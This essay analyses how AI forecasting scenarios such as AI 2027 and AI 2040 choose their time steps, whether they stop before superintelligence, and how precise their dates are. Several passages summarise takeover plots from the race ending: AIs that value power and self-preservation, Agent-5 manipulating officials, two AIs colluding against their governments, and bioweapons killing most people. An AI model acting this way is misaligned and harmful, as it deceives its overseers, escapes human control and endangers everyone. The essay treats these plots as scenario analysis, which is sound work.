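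Filan asked Lifland why the takeover needs another two years if the AI is so much better than people at everything. Lifland replied that the AIs effectively control the situation by the end of 2027, so they lose little by waiting, and before they get rid of people they want to be very sure that their robots and factories can keep running without them. He added that the authors didn't feel strongly about the number and hadn't thought much about the exact timing. He also saw a tension in the story, because the AIs have to be very confident that humans won't take back control but not confident enough in their own industrial base to act.

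Lifland considered two reasons why an AI might still hurry. Some people argue that every year of delay puts a few more galaxies permanently out of reach, but his team thinks the loss is too small a share of the available resources to matter. He also mentioned that a freak event, such as a solar flare or an asteroid, might threaten an AI that waits, but he did not settle how much weight this deserves.

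Filan suspected that some slower process, probably construction, was holding the AIs back, and Lifland agreed that this was the basic logic. Two other explanations fit the yearly headings. Months may have stopped mattering because people no longer decide anything, or the authors may have known too little to pick a month. All three explanations could be true, but they make different predictions about where else long steps should appear.

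### Factories take longer than research

Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *My Takeaways From AI 2027* (2025) separates bottlenecks to AI progress, such as scarce computing power, from bottlenecks to automation, such as regulations and the time it takes to build a factory. Taking both seriously leads to a forecast of gradual takeoff over decades. *AI 2027* argues that smarter AI researchers can mostly get around the shortage of computing power by using it more efficiently. But factories still take time to build, and they dominate the scenario from 2028.

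The industrial explosion starts with converting existing factories, much as car plants switched to making planes and tanks in the Second World War. The AIs design robots and use phones and augmented-reality glasses to direct human workers in the details of construction. The robots then help to build better factories, which make better robots. Some of the output goes to weapons and consumer goods, but most expands manufacturing capacity. By the end of 2028, the special economic zones where this happens produce a million new robots a month.

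AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* argues against expecting a separate delay for robot software, because an AI that can do every remote job has already mastered spatial reasoning, physical prediction and real-time control, and can therefore operate a robot. If that is right, the remaining delay is in getting equipment and materials.

Measured by production, the yearly steps are not especially long. Today's economy doubles about every 20 years. The robot economy would double in about a year on its own, and slightly faster with trade with the human economy. *AI 2027* has economic growth speeding up by about 1.5 orders of magnitude (a factor of roughly 32) over a few years, which would cut the doubling time from 20 years to seven or eight months. At that rate, one yearly chapter covers about as much proportional growth as 30 years in the modern economy.

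This works only if the doubling time stays near a year, and Kokotajlo and colleagues treat that number as a rough estimate. A car factory makes its own weight in cars in less than a year, but some plants and insects double in weeks, and bacteria in hours. They also imagine an artificial alga that doubles twice a day and covers the oceans in two months. If the robot economy doubled every month, a yearly heading would cover twelve doublings, or about 4,000-fold growth, and the case for short steps would be as strong as it was in 2027.

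### The slowdown ending as a test

The slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, written by the same authors, describes a similar industrial explosion in which people keep more control. Superintelligence arrives in April 2028, but the headings stay monthly until November, then become yearly for 2029 and 2030. The table counts words as the earlier tables do.

| Period | Months | Words | Pace (months per 1,000 words) |
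|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Slowdown, April–July 2028 | 4 | 1,296 | 3.1 |
| Slowdown, August–November 2028 | 4 | 475 | 8.4 |
| Slowdown, 2029 | 12 | 380 | 31.6 |
| Slowdown, 2030 | 12 | 167 | 71.9 |
| Race, 2028 | 12 | 618 | 19.4 |
| Race, 2029 | 12 | 454 | 26.4 |
| Race, 2030 | 12 | 338 | 35.5 |

The slowdown ending spends more words on its first eight months of superintelligence than the race ending spends on three years.

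Construction can't explain the difference. The slowdown ending has the same kind of robot economy, and "the bottleneck is physical" in its February 2028 chapter too. American car factories make about a million cars a month, so converting a tenth of them might yield 100,000 robots a month. If the pace of factories alone caused the switch to yearly headings, the switch should have come in 2028 here too. Ignorance about superintelligence doesn't explain the difference either, since the authors knew no more about Safer-4, this ending's superintelligence, than about its counterpart in the other ending.

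Human politics fills the extra months. The Vice President accepts his party's nomination in May, American and Chinese delegations meet in June, the two countries agree to a treaty in July, and they start replacing their chips in August. In September voters ask who controls the AIs, and in November they choose a president. The yearly headings begin right after the election. In the race ending they begin right after December 2027, which the text calls "probably the last month" in which humans had a plausible chance of controlling their future. So the loss of human control fits the change of step better than the other two explanations.

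Human power doesn't fully explain the monthly headings, because people don't decide much in the slowdown ending either. AIs steer both delegations at the June summit. In July, the two superintelligences negotiate the real treaty and write a decoy version for the public. The headings may owe more to the American electoral calendar, which provides fixed dates to write towards. The November chapter has only 31 words, so its pace is already about the same as the 2029 chapter's, and without the election it would hardly need its own heading.

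One passage appears almost word for word in both endings. In it, AIs in government manage job losses so skilfully that people are happy about them, growth is "stratospheric", and politicians become generous. The passage is headed "2028: The AI Economy" in the race ending and "October 2028: The AI Economy" in the slowdown ending. The slowdown heading covers a month instead of a year because of the events around it, not because the authors knew more about the economy in that branch.

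Some evidence suggests that ignorance also played a part. Superintelligence arrives four months later in the slowdown ending than in the race ending, yet officials in the slowdown ending expect to reach a million robots a month by mid-2028, about half a year before the race ending does. The two figures may count different machines, and the officials' projection could be wrong. Still, the mismatch suggests that the authors worked out the industrial dates less closely than the research dates, and Lifland's remark about timing would suggest the same.

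### Scenarios with long steps throughout

Many authors never use monthly steps. *A History of the Future, 2025-2040* (2025), by the pseudonymous blogger L Rudolf L, is in three parts, which cover 2025 to 2027, 2027 to 2030, and 2030 to 2040. Marius Hobbhahn's "The next decades might be wild" (2022) mostly moves by the decade. Both authors lengthened their steps even though they expect AI to transform the world within the period they describe, which is the usual reason to shorten them.

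Steps probably lengthen because more distant events are harder to date. Suppose an author's estimate of how fast AI progresses could be 20% too high or too low. The date of an event expected in two years could be off by about five months, and that of an event expected in 15 years by three years. A monthly heading would be slightly too narrow for the near event and far too narrow for the distant one. An author who wanted every date to be about equally reliable would lengthen the steps in proportion to their distance from the present, and the lengths of L Rudolf L's parts roughly follow this pattern.

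Predictions that go past a scenario's stopping point may give the order of events without dates. A commenter who continued L Rudolf L's story beyond 2040 expected serious robot industry on the moon before Mars, because the moon is closer and has more useful minerals.

*Advanced AI Possible Futures*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), contains five year-by-year scenarios with ten endings in total. The scenarios are arranged by how fast AI develops and how concentrated that development is. In "The Plateau", models get smarter by 2026 but still make basic reasoning mistakes, and a data shortage limits further progress. By 2027, attention has moved to smaller, cheaper models that run locally. The story splits by 2029 into one ending where slower, decentralised AI brings trust and wide access, and another called "Decentralised Mayhem".

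Yearly steps suit "The Plateau" because nothing in it accelerates. If the frontier has barely moved since 2027, 2028 doesn't need to be divided into months. CFG also uses yearly storylines for its faster scenarios, so the headings don't show which futures are fast. CFG says it consulted existing scenario projects, including AI 2027, so it presumably knew about the monthly approach and chose a common format that makes the five stories easier to compare.

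A scenario can also take long steps while using a fast forecast borrowed from another work. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control*, by Steven Veld, deliberately keeps the timeline of AI 2027 so that fewer things change at once. But its first heading covers January to April 2027, for which AI 2027 has four headings. The story is about several rival AIs, and Veld expects much the same dynamics if the events took place in 2030 or 2035, so the exact month of a breakthrough matters little.

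### *AI 2040*

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, subtitled "Plan A", is the most useful test because the team that wrote the monthly chapters of *AI 2027* returned to yearly ones. Four of its six named authors, Kokotajlo, Larsen, Lifland and Dean, had worked on the earlier scenario, according to the *AI 2040 Plan A thread* on the Effective Altruism Forum. Hamamoto's *What Is AI 2040?* describes a 90-page PDF that goes year by year from 2027 to 2040.

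In this story, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without a treaty. The American and Chinese governments prevent that by moving nearly all AI chips into data centres that each side can inspect. They cap AI capabilities and start raising the cap together in the early 2030s. In the mid-2030s they stop at AIs about as good as the top human experts and use them to work on alignment, the problem of giving AIs the goals their makers intend. The 2038 chapter presents alignment as a science. People begin to trust the AIs in 2039 and hand over control to them in 2040.

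The treaty removes most of the need for short time steps. According to a passage quoted in *A Short Summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, AI would go from outdoing top experts to superintelligence in only two months if nobody intervened. Under the treaty, this takes about five years. An author would need at least monthly headings to follow the research without intervention, but yearly headings are enough with the treaty.

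The steps keep up less well with economic growth. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), a write-up of Luisa Rodriguez's interview with Kokotajlo, growth reaches about 85% a year by 2032–33. Governments then limit it to one doubling a year by capping computing power and letting countries trade their allowances. A footnote to the scenario has world output growing about 200-fold during the 2030s, an average of 70% a year, or a doubling about every 16 months. At today's rate, the economic growth in an average chapter would take 15 years.

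Other quantities change even faster. The government pays every American a citizen's dividend, which rises from $25,000 a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for extreme deflation, according to Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). If this 64-fold rise were steady, the payment would grow eightfold between one chapter and the next. By 2036–37, only 8% of Americans have jobs. The yearly chapters of "What 2026 looks like" contain no comparable changes.

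*AI 2040* also complicates the idea that human decisions call for monthly headings. Humans stay in charge until 2040 and their decisions matter most in the story, yet the chapters are yearly. Part of the reason may be length. The earlier scenario averaged 546 words per month for 2027, and at that rate, monthly chapters covering fourteen years would run to about 92,000 words. The treaty also gives people more time to decide. In the autumn of 2027 in the earlier scenario, a committee has to choose quickly because its Chinese rival is two months behind, whereas under Plan A the two governments can extend the pause if alignment is still unsolved.

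Human thought is still hard to speed up, so society in *AI 2040* changes less than the pace of its AIs would suggest. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that he expects a pace between that of humans and that of AIs, because people can consult AI assistants that think 100 times faster than they do. A year is a reasonable unit for describing a society that changes quickly but still has to hold elections, negotiate and argue about religion, though a poor one for following what the AIs do.

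Alexander gives three main reasons why the plan should take a decade or two instead of fifty years. Arms control agreements tend to collapse. Either country could hide about 1.5% of its computing power and use it to build dangerous AI in secret, a project the authors estimate would take somewhat more than ten years. And better chips and algorithms would eventually let anyone train such an AI on ordinary academic hardware. These reasons put a rough upper limit on the length of the story, but they don't show that alignment should become a science in 2038 rather than 2036.

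The least certain date is the last one, 2040, when the AIs begin an intelligence explosion soon after people hand over control. Alexander writes on Astral Codex Ten that this timing is "just for narrative flow". Waiting is much less dangerous once trustworthy AIs are in charge, and he thinks people should let them take until 2100 if they want that long to be sure of their work. The intelligence explosion took up most of the 2027 chapters in the earlier scenario but gets only part of one yearly chapter here, because the danger that made each month of 2027 worth following has passed by then.

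After that, the scenario gives almost no dates. The authors moved the division of the galaxies to an epilogue, partly because they worried that policymakers in Washington would find it too strange.

### When speed and ignorance conflict

Writers need shorter steps when progress accelerates, because more happens in each month, but they need longer steps when they can't tell which month an event belongs to. For much of a scenario, one step length can meet both needs. In early 2026, AI research is only 1.5 times faster than normal and the period is less than a year after publication, so a four-month step is short enough to track the research and long enough to allow for the author's uncertainty.

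After superintelligence, no step length suits both the speed of research and the uncertainty of the forecast. The speed of research would call for steps of a few hours, but Kokotajlo and Lifland's 80% interval for when superintelligence arrives is more than 70 years wide. The race ending keeps its steps short to follow the acceleration until December 2027, then lengthens them because of the uncertainty, although research has not slowed down. *AI 2040* avoids most of this conflict by including a treaty that holds research back, so a step of about a year suits both until the last chapter.

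An author can describe fast events within a long step. In the 2030 chapter of *AI 2027*, the AIs build around the remaining human areas for about three months. They then release biological weapons, let them spread unnoticed, and trigger them with a chemical spray, and most people die within hours. The authors had given little thought to exactly when this would happen, but they could estimate how long it would take once it began.

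## Stopping before superintelligence or writing past it

An author who can't tell when later events will happen can lengthen the time step or stop before those events. Kokotajlo has done both. His 2021 essay ends just before 2027, the year that takes up two-thirds of *AI 2027*. *AI 2027* continues for years after its AIs become more capable than the people who wrote it.

There is a serious argument that a careful author should stop before superintelligence because nobody can foresee what happens after it, but it does not explain well why the 2021 essay stopped.

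### Dates, events and final states

*What 2026 looks like* stops at the end of 2026 because its narration is organized by year. By then its AI assistants have just become useful, and almost everything else in the plot is still under way. As Kokotajlo pointed out to Collier, AI produces no economic growth in the essay's 2026. He could have stopped a year earlier by deleting the last chapter, without changing the others.

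A story can also stop at an event. *AI 2027* branches at the October 2027 committee vote, where readers choose an ending. The text up to the vote would by itself be a complete story about how people reach a decision, with nothing about its consequences. The length of such a story depends on its plot, so if the vote came in 2029, the narration would cover two more years.

*AI 2040*, also by the AI Futures Project, nearly stops at an event, because it gives almost no dates after governments stop delaying superintelligence.

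The race ending of *AI 2027* continues to a settled final state. By 2035, datacentres, laboratories and particle colliders cover the Earth. Bioengineered creatures, related to humans roughly as corgis are to wolves, sit in imitation offices and approve of everything the AIs do. A single successor has already replaced the American and Chinese AIs, and no rival or human is left to oppose it. *AI 2027* also mentions theoretical reasons not to expect aliens for another fifty million light years. The AIs still have a galaxy to cross after 2035, but nothing that happens then seems likely to change who is in control.

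Some final states are less settled. In *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander says the team expects that if the AIs turn out to be aligned, power will by default go to between ten and a hundred technology oligarchs and members of the US executive branch. He thinks this group would be too divided to be crushingly dictatorial, though he still calls the result "technofeudalism". Because such a divided group could fall out, a sequel could plausibly change who rules, but it's much harder to imagine one that reverses the race ending.

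### Why the 2021 essay ends in 2026

Kokotajlo planned to continue the story past 2026 until it reached a singularity, extinction, utopia or something similar. In the introduction to the 2021 essay, he wrote that he was posting the chapters for 2022 to 2026 to get feedback that would help him write 2027 and later years. He later told Patel that he had written a chapter on 2027 but deleted it before posting.

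He was blunter in 2025, when he announced the new scenario on LessWrong for the AI Futures Project. He wrote that he had meant to continue to artificial general intelligence and beyond, "but chickened out and just published up till 2026". He did not say what worried him. He may have thought that the later chapters would look foolish or turn out to be wrong.

Alexander writes in *Introducing AI 2027* that the sequel didn't appear because OpenAI hired Kokotajlo a year after the essay, and he had limited freedom to speculate publicly while he worked there. This can't explain why the essay stopped in 2026, because he had already posted it when he was hired. It also explains only part of the delay, since Kokotajlo spent about the first twelve of the nearly 44 months between the essay and *AI 2027* outside OpenAI. Alexander describes the AI Futures Project as Kokotajlo's effort to produce the promised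 sequel.

Kokotajlo did not write, in the essay's introduction or in the 2025 announcement, that the years after 2026 were too hard to predict, and Alexander doesn't suggest it either. *AI 2027* has a box at the end of 2026 explaining that its forecast is much less grounded from there on, but a team wrote that box almost four years after the essay, so it doesn't show why Kokotajlo ended the essay there. If anything, his 2021 plan suggests that unpredictability wasn't the reason, since he expected to be able to write all the way to a singularity. Doubts about predictability might still have been part of what made him lose his nerve.

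He did discuss predictability with Collier, as a reason to expect *AI 2027* to do less well than the essay. The new scenario covers fewer years, which should make prediction easier, but it covers more technological change. The essay follows AI from predicting text to generating it, then to reasoning in writing before answering, and then to acting as agents. *AI 2027* adds large organisations of agents working together, AIs that keep learning while in use, completely new designs and an intelligence explosion.

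By that count, the essay covers three transitions in five years, and the new scenario covers at least four more in under three years. If each transition is a separate chance to go wrong, ordinary forecasting errors could leave an author unable to predict events well before superintelligence.

### Vinge's wall

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge made the classic argument that people can't foresee events beyond superintelligence in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), written for a NASA-sponsored symposium. Vinge expected technology to produce greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

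Vinge's argument is based on how fast problems can be solved. Animals usually adapt no faster than natural selection allows. Humans can imagine the results of an action before trying it, so they can solve many problems thousands of times faster than evolution does. Machines that ran such simulations much faster still would make a comparable break with the human past. They could also design more intelligent machines, even more quickly. The British mathematician I. J. Good had described this "intelligence explosion" in the 1960s, but Vinge thought that Good had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. Vinge called the event a singularity because it is a point where "our models must be discarded".

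Science-fiction writers may have felt this first, because they try to write specific stories about what technology will do. Vinge reports that more and more of them "felt an opaque wall across the future". They had once been able to put the unknowable millions of years away, but now their most careful extrapolations led to it in the near future. By 1993, even interplanetary empires seemed a subject for posthumans, as galactic ones had earlier.

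This is testimony about how writers felt, and a writer can feel stuck for many reasons. But Vinge met the same limit himself. When he asks what happens a month or two, or perhaps a day or two, after the first superhuman intelligence appears, he says he has only analogies to offer, such as the rise of humankind. He therefore stops at an event and gives unpredictability as the reason.

Later in the essay, however, Vinge does discuss what might follow superintelligence, including human extinction, human-like minds doing dull work inside larger machines, and selves that can copy themselves, merge and change size. He gives these things no dates or plot. He seems to have had some general expectations about this period but been unable to write a story about it.

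A scenario writer could turn Vinge's essay into an argument for stopping:

1. After some point, what happens depends on the choices of minds smarter than ours.
2. We cannot predict those choices in detail.
3. An author should not narrate details that nobody can predict.

It would follow that a dated scenario should end when superintelligence arrives, or a little before. Vinge supports the claims about smarter minds and their choices, but these become advice about writing only if authors should leave out what they can't predict, which he doesn't argue.

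It also matters what kind of smarter mind the author imagines. Vinge uses *weak superhumanity* for a mind like ours that runs much faster, and *strong superhumanity* for one that is qualitatively better. He illustrates the difference with a dog's mind, which probably wouldn't produce any human insight even if it ran at very high speed for a thousand subjective years.

An author can still write about weak superhumanity in detail. If AIs think like good engineers but thirty times faster, the author can describe a year of their work by imagining what good engineers would do in thirty years, then allowing for time spent waiting on experiments. *AI 2027* largely describes this kind of AI in the spring of 2027. OpenBrain has the equivalent of 50,000 copies of the best human coder, each sped up thirtyfold, while its human staff still supply much of the judgment about which research to pursue.

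In AI 2027, a single copy of the newest AI, Agent-4, is better at AI research than any human by September 2027, even when it runs at human speed. Its successor, Agent-5, is twice as far beyond the best human genius in that field as the genius is beyond a typical OpenBrain scientist. These AIs are strongly superhuman, at first in one field and then in all of them. AI 2027 therefore becomes uncertain in stages, marking increases in its authors' uncertainty at the end of 2026 and again in October 2027, whereas Vinge's image suggests a single barrier.

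### Limits on smarter minds

Even a superintelligence needs chips, materials and time. In September 2027, *AI 2027* has 300,000 copies of Agent-4 thinking about 50 times faster than people, which makes them comparable to 15 million researchers. Algorithmic progress speeds up only about fiftyfold, because computing power limits how many experiments they can run. Without knowing the AIs' ideas, an author can use a bottleneck like this to estimate how much they achieve.

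Physics sets firmer limits. Alpha Centauri is four light years away, a distance mentioned in the race ending, so a spacecraft that left in 2035 could not arrive before 2039, however intelligent its designer.

People and their institutions also limit what the AI can do after it has surpassed everyone in ability, while people still control the hardware. In December 2027 of the race ending, Agent-5 could plausibly launch a coup, but people could probably still unplug it if they tried, so it works patiently through the existing political system. In 2028, new medicines appear every week but still need FDA approval, which is faster than ever but painfully slow by the AI's standards.

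Outcomes therefore don't depend entirely on choices we can't understand. But these limits mostly rule things out, and they leave a great many possibilities open. For example, *AI 2027* gives reference points for how fast a robot economy could double, and they cover roughly a 700-fold range. It compares estimating this speed to asking the inventors of the steam engine how long a modern car factory takes to produce its own weight in cars. The scenario's two endings also obey the same physical laws, yet almost everyone dies in one and people stay in control in the other.

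Forecasters also misjudge limits they could have worked out, even on questions that have nothing to do with superintelligence. Kokotajlo told Collier that he had expected AI assistants to play video games with their users by 2026. He had overlooked the cost of processing the images, which would be high compared with the extra revenue, and he thought he should have done more rough arithmetic on the business case. He also overestimated how fast companies could build chip factories.

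Known limits are most useful for estimating how soon something could happen, and much less useful for predicting what an AI will choose to do within them.

### Predicting the winner without the moves

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, has used chess to explain how we can predict that an opponent will win without predicting the opponent's moves. A club player can't predict every move a world champion will make, because if she could, she could play those moves herself and be just as strong. But she can be confident that he will beat her, because he is the better player.

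The Elo rating system, which chess organisations use to rank players, gives a sense of the numbers. If one player is rated *D* points above another, the stronger player's expected score per game is

E = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−D/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. A lead of 200 points gives an expected score of 0.76, a lead of 400 points gives 0.91, and a lead of 800 points gives 0.99. The result becomes easier to predict as the gap in skill grows.

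Suppose a club player facing a champion has an even chance of guessing each of the champion's next 40 moves. Her chance of guessing all 40 is about one in a trillion. If she wrote an account of the game in advance, she would almost certainly name the right winner but get some of the moves wrong.

Vinge makes a prediction of this kind. He imagines a person locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly. He thinks there is little doubt that the prisoner, over some years of their own time, could come up with "helpful advice" that would lead to freedom. He doesn't say what the advice would be, and his argument doesn't depend on those details.

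So we may know a lot about where a smarter mind's choices will lead even when we can't predict the choices in detail. This answers part of the case for stopping, since an author could narrate the result and leave out the moves. But chess is a favourable example, and a dated scenario differs from it in important ways.

People watching a chess game usually know what the players are trying to do. But a champion who is teaching a child might prefer a long game to a quick win, and an observer who didn't know this would predict the wrong result. A scenario writer doesn't know what the AIs are trying to do, and Lifland's team thought that even the goals they chose for the AIs were improbable.

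AI 2027 uses the hypothesis that an AI comes to value things like power, knowledge and self-preservation for their own sake. Agent-4 then designs Agent-5 around the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4, and leaves most questions about its deeper values for later. This choice makes the takeover easier to predict than many other choices would. AIs with very different final goals might all want resources and protection from being switched off, so the broad plot could still hold if the exact goal were wrong. The 2035 scene depends much more on the details, because AIs with slightly different drives might not create imitation offices.

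Chess ratings are also less informative when the players are evenly matched. In the race ending, China's AI in early 2028 is only mildly superhuman, but it alone really understands what Agent-5 is doing. The two AIs have somewhat different goals and agree to support each other against humans. It is fairly easy to predict that two such AIs would outmanoeuvre their governments, but much harder to predict that they would make a deal with each other, or on what terms.

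The comparison is almost no help with dates. A club player who is sure that the champion will win doesn't know whether the game will last 25 moves or 60. Similarly, "the AI gains control" could be a safe prediction while "in mid-2030" is little more than a guess, but an author who uses dated headings has to make both.

### Showing one way to win

A weaker player can still support the prediction that the champion will win by finding one sequence of moves from the current position that leads to checkmate. The champion may well choose a different and better one, but the weaker player's sequence shows that a win is possible.

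*AI 2027* uses this approach for Agent-5's political influence. In a box, the authors say that a superintelligence might be able to talk a person into almost anything, but they aren't sure, so they don't depict it. Agent-5 instead lobbies in ordinary ways, by offering useful advice, trading small favours and quickly producing evidence for a story that many officials already want to believe. According to the authors, the plot would make sense even if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist.

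This lets them write about superhuman persuasion without inventing any. The one sample of Agent-5's lobbying is deliberately generic, with a "Senator X" who is interested in "such-and-such". Otherwise the prose mostly leaves out Agent-5's advice and describes how people react to it, which is to find it extremely compelling.

The biological weapons in 2030 have a similar role. Lifland told Filan that once everyone defers to misaligned AIs that run everything, the team regards the outcome as overdetermined, meaning that any of many mechanisms would be enough to cause it. They chose one because the story needed one. A critic who shows that this attack would fail has found a real error in the scenario, but hasn't shown that people would survive the other possibilities.

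A route like this is persuasive only if the opponents in the story defend themselves well, and an author who writes both sides can make the defenders careless without noticing. The team ran about 25 tabletop exercises and got feedback from more than 100 people, which should have caught some of these mistakes. But a person playing the AI can only come up with human plans, however clever, so the exercises test weak superhumanity better than strong superhumanity.

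The approach also shows only what an AI could do. An AI that could take over by lobbying might never want to, or might wait for a century. Readers still have to accept the authors' guesses about the AI's goals to believe the sequence of events in the race ending.

### Why AI 2027 continues

*AI 2027* accepts much of the case for stopping, including the comparison with a much better chess player, in a box titled "Our uncertainty continues to increase" just before the October 2027 vote.

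They continue anyway, because "the spirit of this project calls for concreteness". They could have written that such an intelligent system would find some way to win, and ended there, but they think the project would have lost much of its value. They say that having to be concrete while they researched the scenario and ran their exercises gave them a much better sense of the strategic landscape.

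This is a reply to the claim that authors shouldn't narrate what nobody can predict. It treats a detailed story as a way of thinking, which can be useful even if the details are wrong. The introduction to *AI 2027* makes a similar case. It calls its task impossible, like predicting how a third world war in 2027 would go, but points out that the American military still finds it valuable to game out a conflict over Taiwan. It concedes that superhuman AI would be an even larger departure from past cases. Also, no past war has had a superhuman AI as a participant.

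Whether the reply works depends on what the details are for. One use is to raise questions that an author would otherwise miss. Kokotajlo gave Collier an example from the 2021 essay. He only thought to ask how chatbots come to talk about their own feelings and their place in the world when he reached that part of the story. This shows that writing the next period can raise unplanned questions, but that chapter describes fairly modest AI, so it's weak evidence about what an author would learn by writing past superintelligence.

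The 2029 treaty in the race ending seems to be a similar case at a higher level of technology. To end their arms race, the United States and China replace their AIs with a jointly designed successor. A box in *AI 2027* considers what would happen if one side cheated when the replacement was 30% complete. The cheater would have to fight the 30% of its own infrastructure that already ran treaty-abiding AIs, as well as everything on the other side. Both countries could hide some datacentres, but once most of their systems had changed over, those systems would hunt for the hidden datacentres. This reasoning might be useful to someone designing a real treaty even if nothing else in the story happens. A scenario that stopped in December 2027 would have little reason to include it.

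Details also give critics something to disagree with. Lifland told Filan that many people say there could be "some sort of AI takeover" without working out what it would look like. His team wanted to provide a starting point so that others could identify the step they found implausible. The October box invites readers to write their own branch from wherever they think the story first goes wrong. The AI Futures Project later said that *AI 2040* was similarly meant to work things out step by step instead of relying on abstractions "like doom or utopia". If a scenario stops at superintelligence, two people can agree with every chapter without noticing that they expect opposite results.

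Another reason AI 2027 gives is that concrete predictions make it possible to check years later who was right. This works for the claims about 2025 and 2026, but less well for the later chapters. If the last part of the race ending came true, almost nobody would be alive to check. And if superintelligence arrived in a different way, or under different political conditions, the later chapters would describe a situation that never arose, so they couldn't be scored.

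These reasons make a good case for writing past superintelligence as an exercise, but a weaker one for publishing the result as a story with dates. The team could have kept the exercise private, or published the treaty analysis as an essay. In defense of the story format, Lifland told Filan that a scenario makes the subject feel more pressing and real than an abstract argument does, and that people are more likely to finish it.

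### When readers take invention for knowledge

A scenario that feels real can lead readers to believe details its writers made up because they had to write something. Lifland told Filan that adding detail makes a statement more useful to examine but less likely to be true. For example, "an AI gains control" must be at least as probable as "an AI gains control by releasing pathogens", because it includes that case and many others. But the version with pathogens is easier to picture, so a reader could easily think it is better supported.

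AI 2027 gives few signs in its prose of where knowledge ends. After the October box, the race ending has 300,000 copies of Agent-4 working at 60 times human speed, and then 400,000 copies of Agent-5. In 2030, the AI releases a dozen biological weapons. These figures look as exact as the earlier ones for computing power, although AI 2027 had already compared its forecasters' position to that of a weak chess player.

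How vivid a passage is doesn't show how confident the authors are in it, because a lively scene may reflect good writing more than strong evidence. Lifland told Filan that Alexander rewrote several drafts, including the final one, to make them much more engaging. On its website, the team jokes that Alexander wrote the fun parts and everyone else wrote the boring ones.

The warning in the October box helps, but readers can miss it. On the website, they have to expand the box to read it. In the PDF, it is in an appendix, away from the chapters it applies to.

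In November 2025, more than seven months after publication, the team added a note to the introduction of *AI 2027* "to prevent misunderstandings". It reminds readers that 2027 was only the most likely year. If some readers took even the year in the title for a firm prediction, others could easily take the later chapters that way too.

Detail can also make readers trust a scenario less. Collier told Kokotajlo that parts of the scenario had felt like science fiction to her, and that many readers asked why they should trust it at all. Lifland sees a similar danger in adding more strange events, because each would give critics something improbable to attack. A reader who rejects the entire forecast because of the imitation offices makes much the same mistake as one who believes in them, since both treat an illustrative detail as something the forecast depends on.

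An author can reduce the problem without stopping early, for example by saying in the main text which parts of a chapter are necessary to the plot and which are arbitrary, or by writing more than one continuation. Lifland told Filan that the team wrote two endings partly because they worried that a single one would make them look more confident than they were. The endings differ completely on whether people survive, but much less on timing. They share every date up to the October vote, and their dates for superintelligence are four months apart.

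## How much precision a month in a heading claims

Because the two endings of *AI 2027* have such similar timing, readers can't use them to judge how uncertain the dates are. A heading such as "June 2027" can look like a claim to know what will happen in that month, two years ahead.

Read literally, the heading means that OpenBrain's progress multiplier reaches 10 in June 2027. It could also mean that this happens after the superhuman coder of March and before the superhuman AI researcher of August, or that progress is fast enough for those two AIs to arrive only five months apart. If the whole story happened exactly a year late, every date would be wrong, but the order and the rate of progress would be right. If everything after April 2025 took twice as long as predicted, only the order would be right.

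The date is the weakest of these claims. Even the year an author considers most likely can be improbable. If a forecaster gives 2027 a 20% chance and has no reason to prefer one month to another, the chance for June 2027 is less than 2%.

### Five times faster or slower

In a box at the end of the 2026 chapters of *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate how far off their pace could be. In the scenario, the AIs go from doing most of a research engineer's job at OpenBrain to outperforming all humans at everything during 2027. That pace is roughly their median guess, but they think progress could plausibly be up to about five times slower or faster.

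The year's progress could therefore take anywhere from 2.4 months to five years. If it began on schedule in January 2027, it would end between mid-March 2027 and the end of 2031. The events of June would happen in the first week of February 2027 at the fastest pace, and would run from February to June 2029 at the slowest.

The range is so wide because of the feedback that starts to matter in 2027. The earlier chapters rest on steady trends, so progress that runs 10% slower than expected arrives 10% late. Once AIs do much of the research, a small error in estimating how much they help changes when the next AI arrives, which changes how much help is available after that.

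The scenario gives no probability for the fivefold range, and the range doesn't quite match Kokotajlo and Lifland's 80% interval for superintelligence, which runs from June 2027 to some time after 2100. If the story's nine-month takeoff went five times faster, it would end before May 2027, earlier than the interval begins. If it went five times slower, it would end in December 2030, about 70 years before the interval does. Kokotajlo and Lifland's assumption of fixed computing power probably explains part of that long tail, but a reader who saw only the box would still underestimate how slow they thought takeoff could be.

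Even the order of events depends partly on the rate, because people don't speed up along with the research. At the fast end of the range, the events of May would happen in late January, and superintelligence would arrive in mid-March, before the end of the two months that OpenBrain's staff have to get security clearances. The AI milestones would probably still come in the same order, since each AI helps to build the next, but the political events would happen at different points between them.

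### Errors of detail and errors of timing

A scenario can also get its details wrong. If it makes 15 independent claims, each with a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is 0.9¹⁵, or about 21%.

Replacing a yearly heading with monthly ones makes a story less probable only if it adds claims. An author who writes under "2027" that China steals the AI in February and the committee votes in October has claimed as much as one who puts the two events under separate monthly headings. If the yearly chapter gave no months, monthly headings would add claims about when the events happen.

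The monthly dates in a scenario aren't independent claims. If twelve dates each had a 90% chance of being right and their errors were unrelated, all twelve would be right about 28% of the time. But if the only possible error were a mistake about speed that made every date wrong, all twelve would be right 90% of the time.

Lifland told Filan that he thinks the time until AI automates coding is strongly correlated with the speed of takeoff afterwards, because both depend on how much capability a given amount of computing power and algorithmic progress produces. If coding takes longer than expected to automate, the later milestones will probably also need more computing power and algorithmic progress than expected, so their dates will probably be too early as well.

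This matters when a reader revises the scenario's dates. Suppose the superhuman coder arrives in March 2028, a year late. Moving every later event by a year would put superintelligence in December 2028. But the first 23 months of the scenario would have taken 35 months, about one and a half times as long as predicted. If takeoff slowed by the same factor, its nine months would become almost 14, and superintelligence would arrive in spring 2029.

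### Grading the pace

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), published on 12 February 2026, gave the first measurement of the scenario's error in speed. It scored how fast various quantities had moved relative to the scenario, so a score of 0.5 means that a quantity moved half as fast as predicted. It estimated overall progress at roughly 65% of the predicted pace.

The individual results varied a lot:

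- On SWE-bench Verified, a test in which AIs fix real software problems, the scenario had the best score rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It reached 74.5%.
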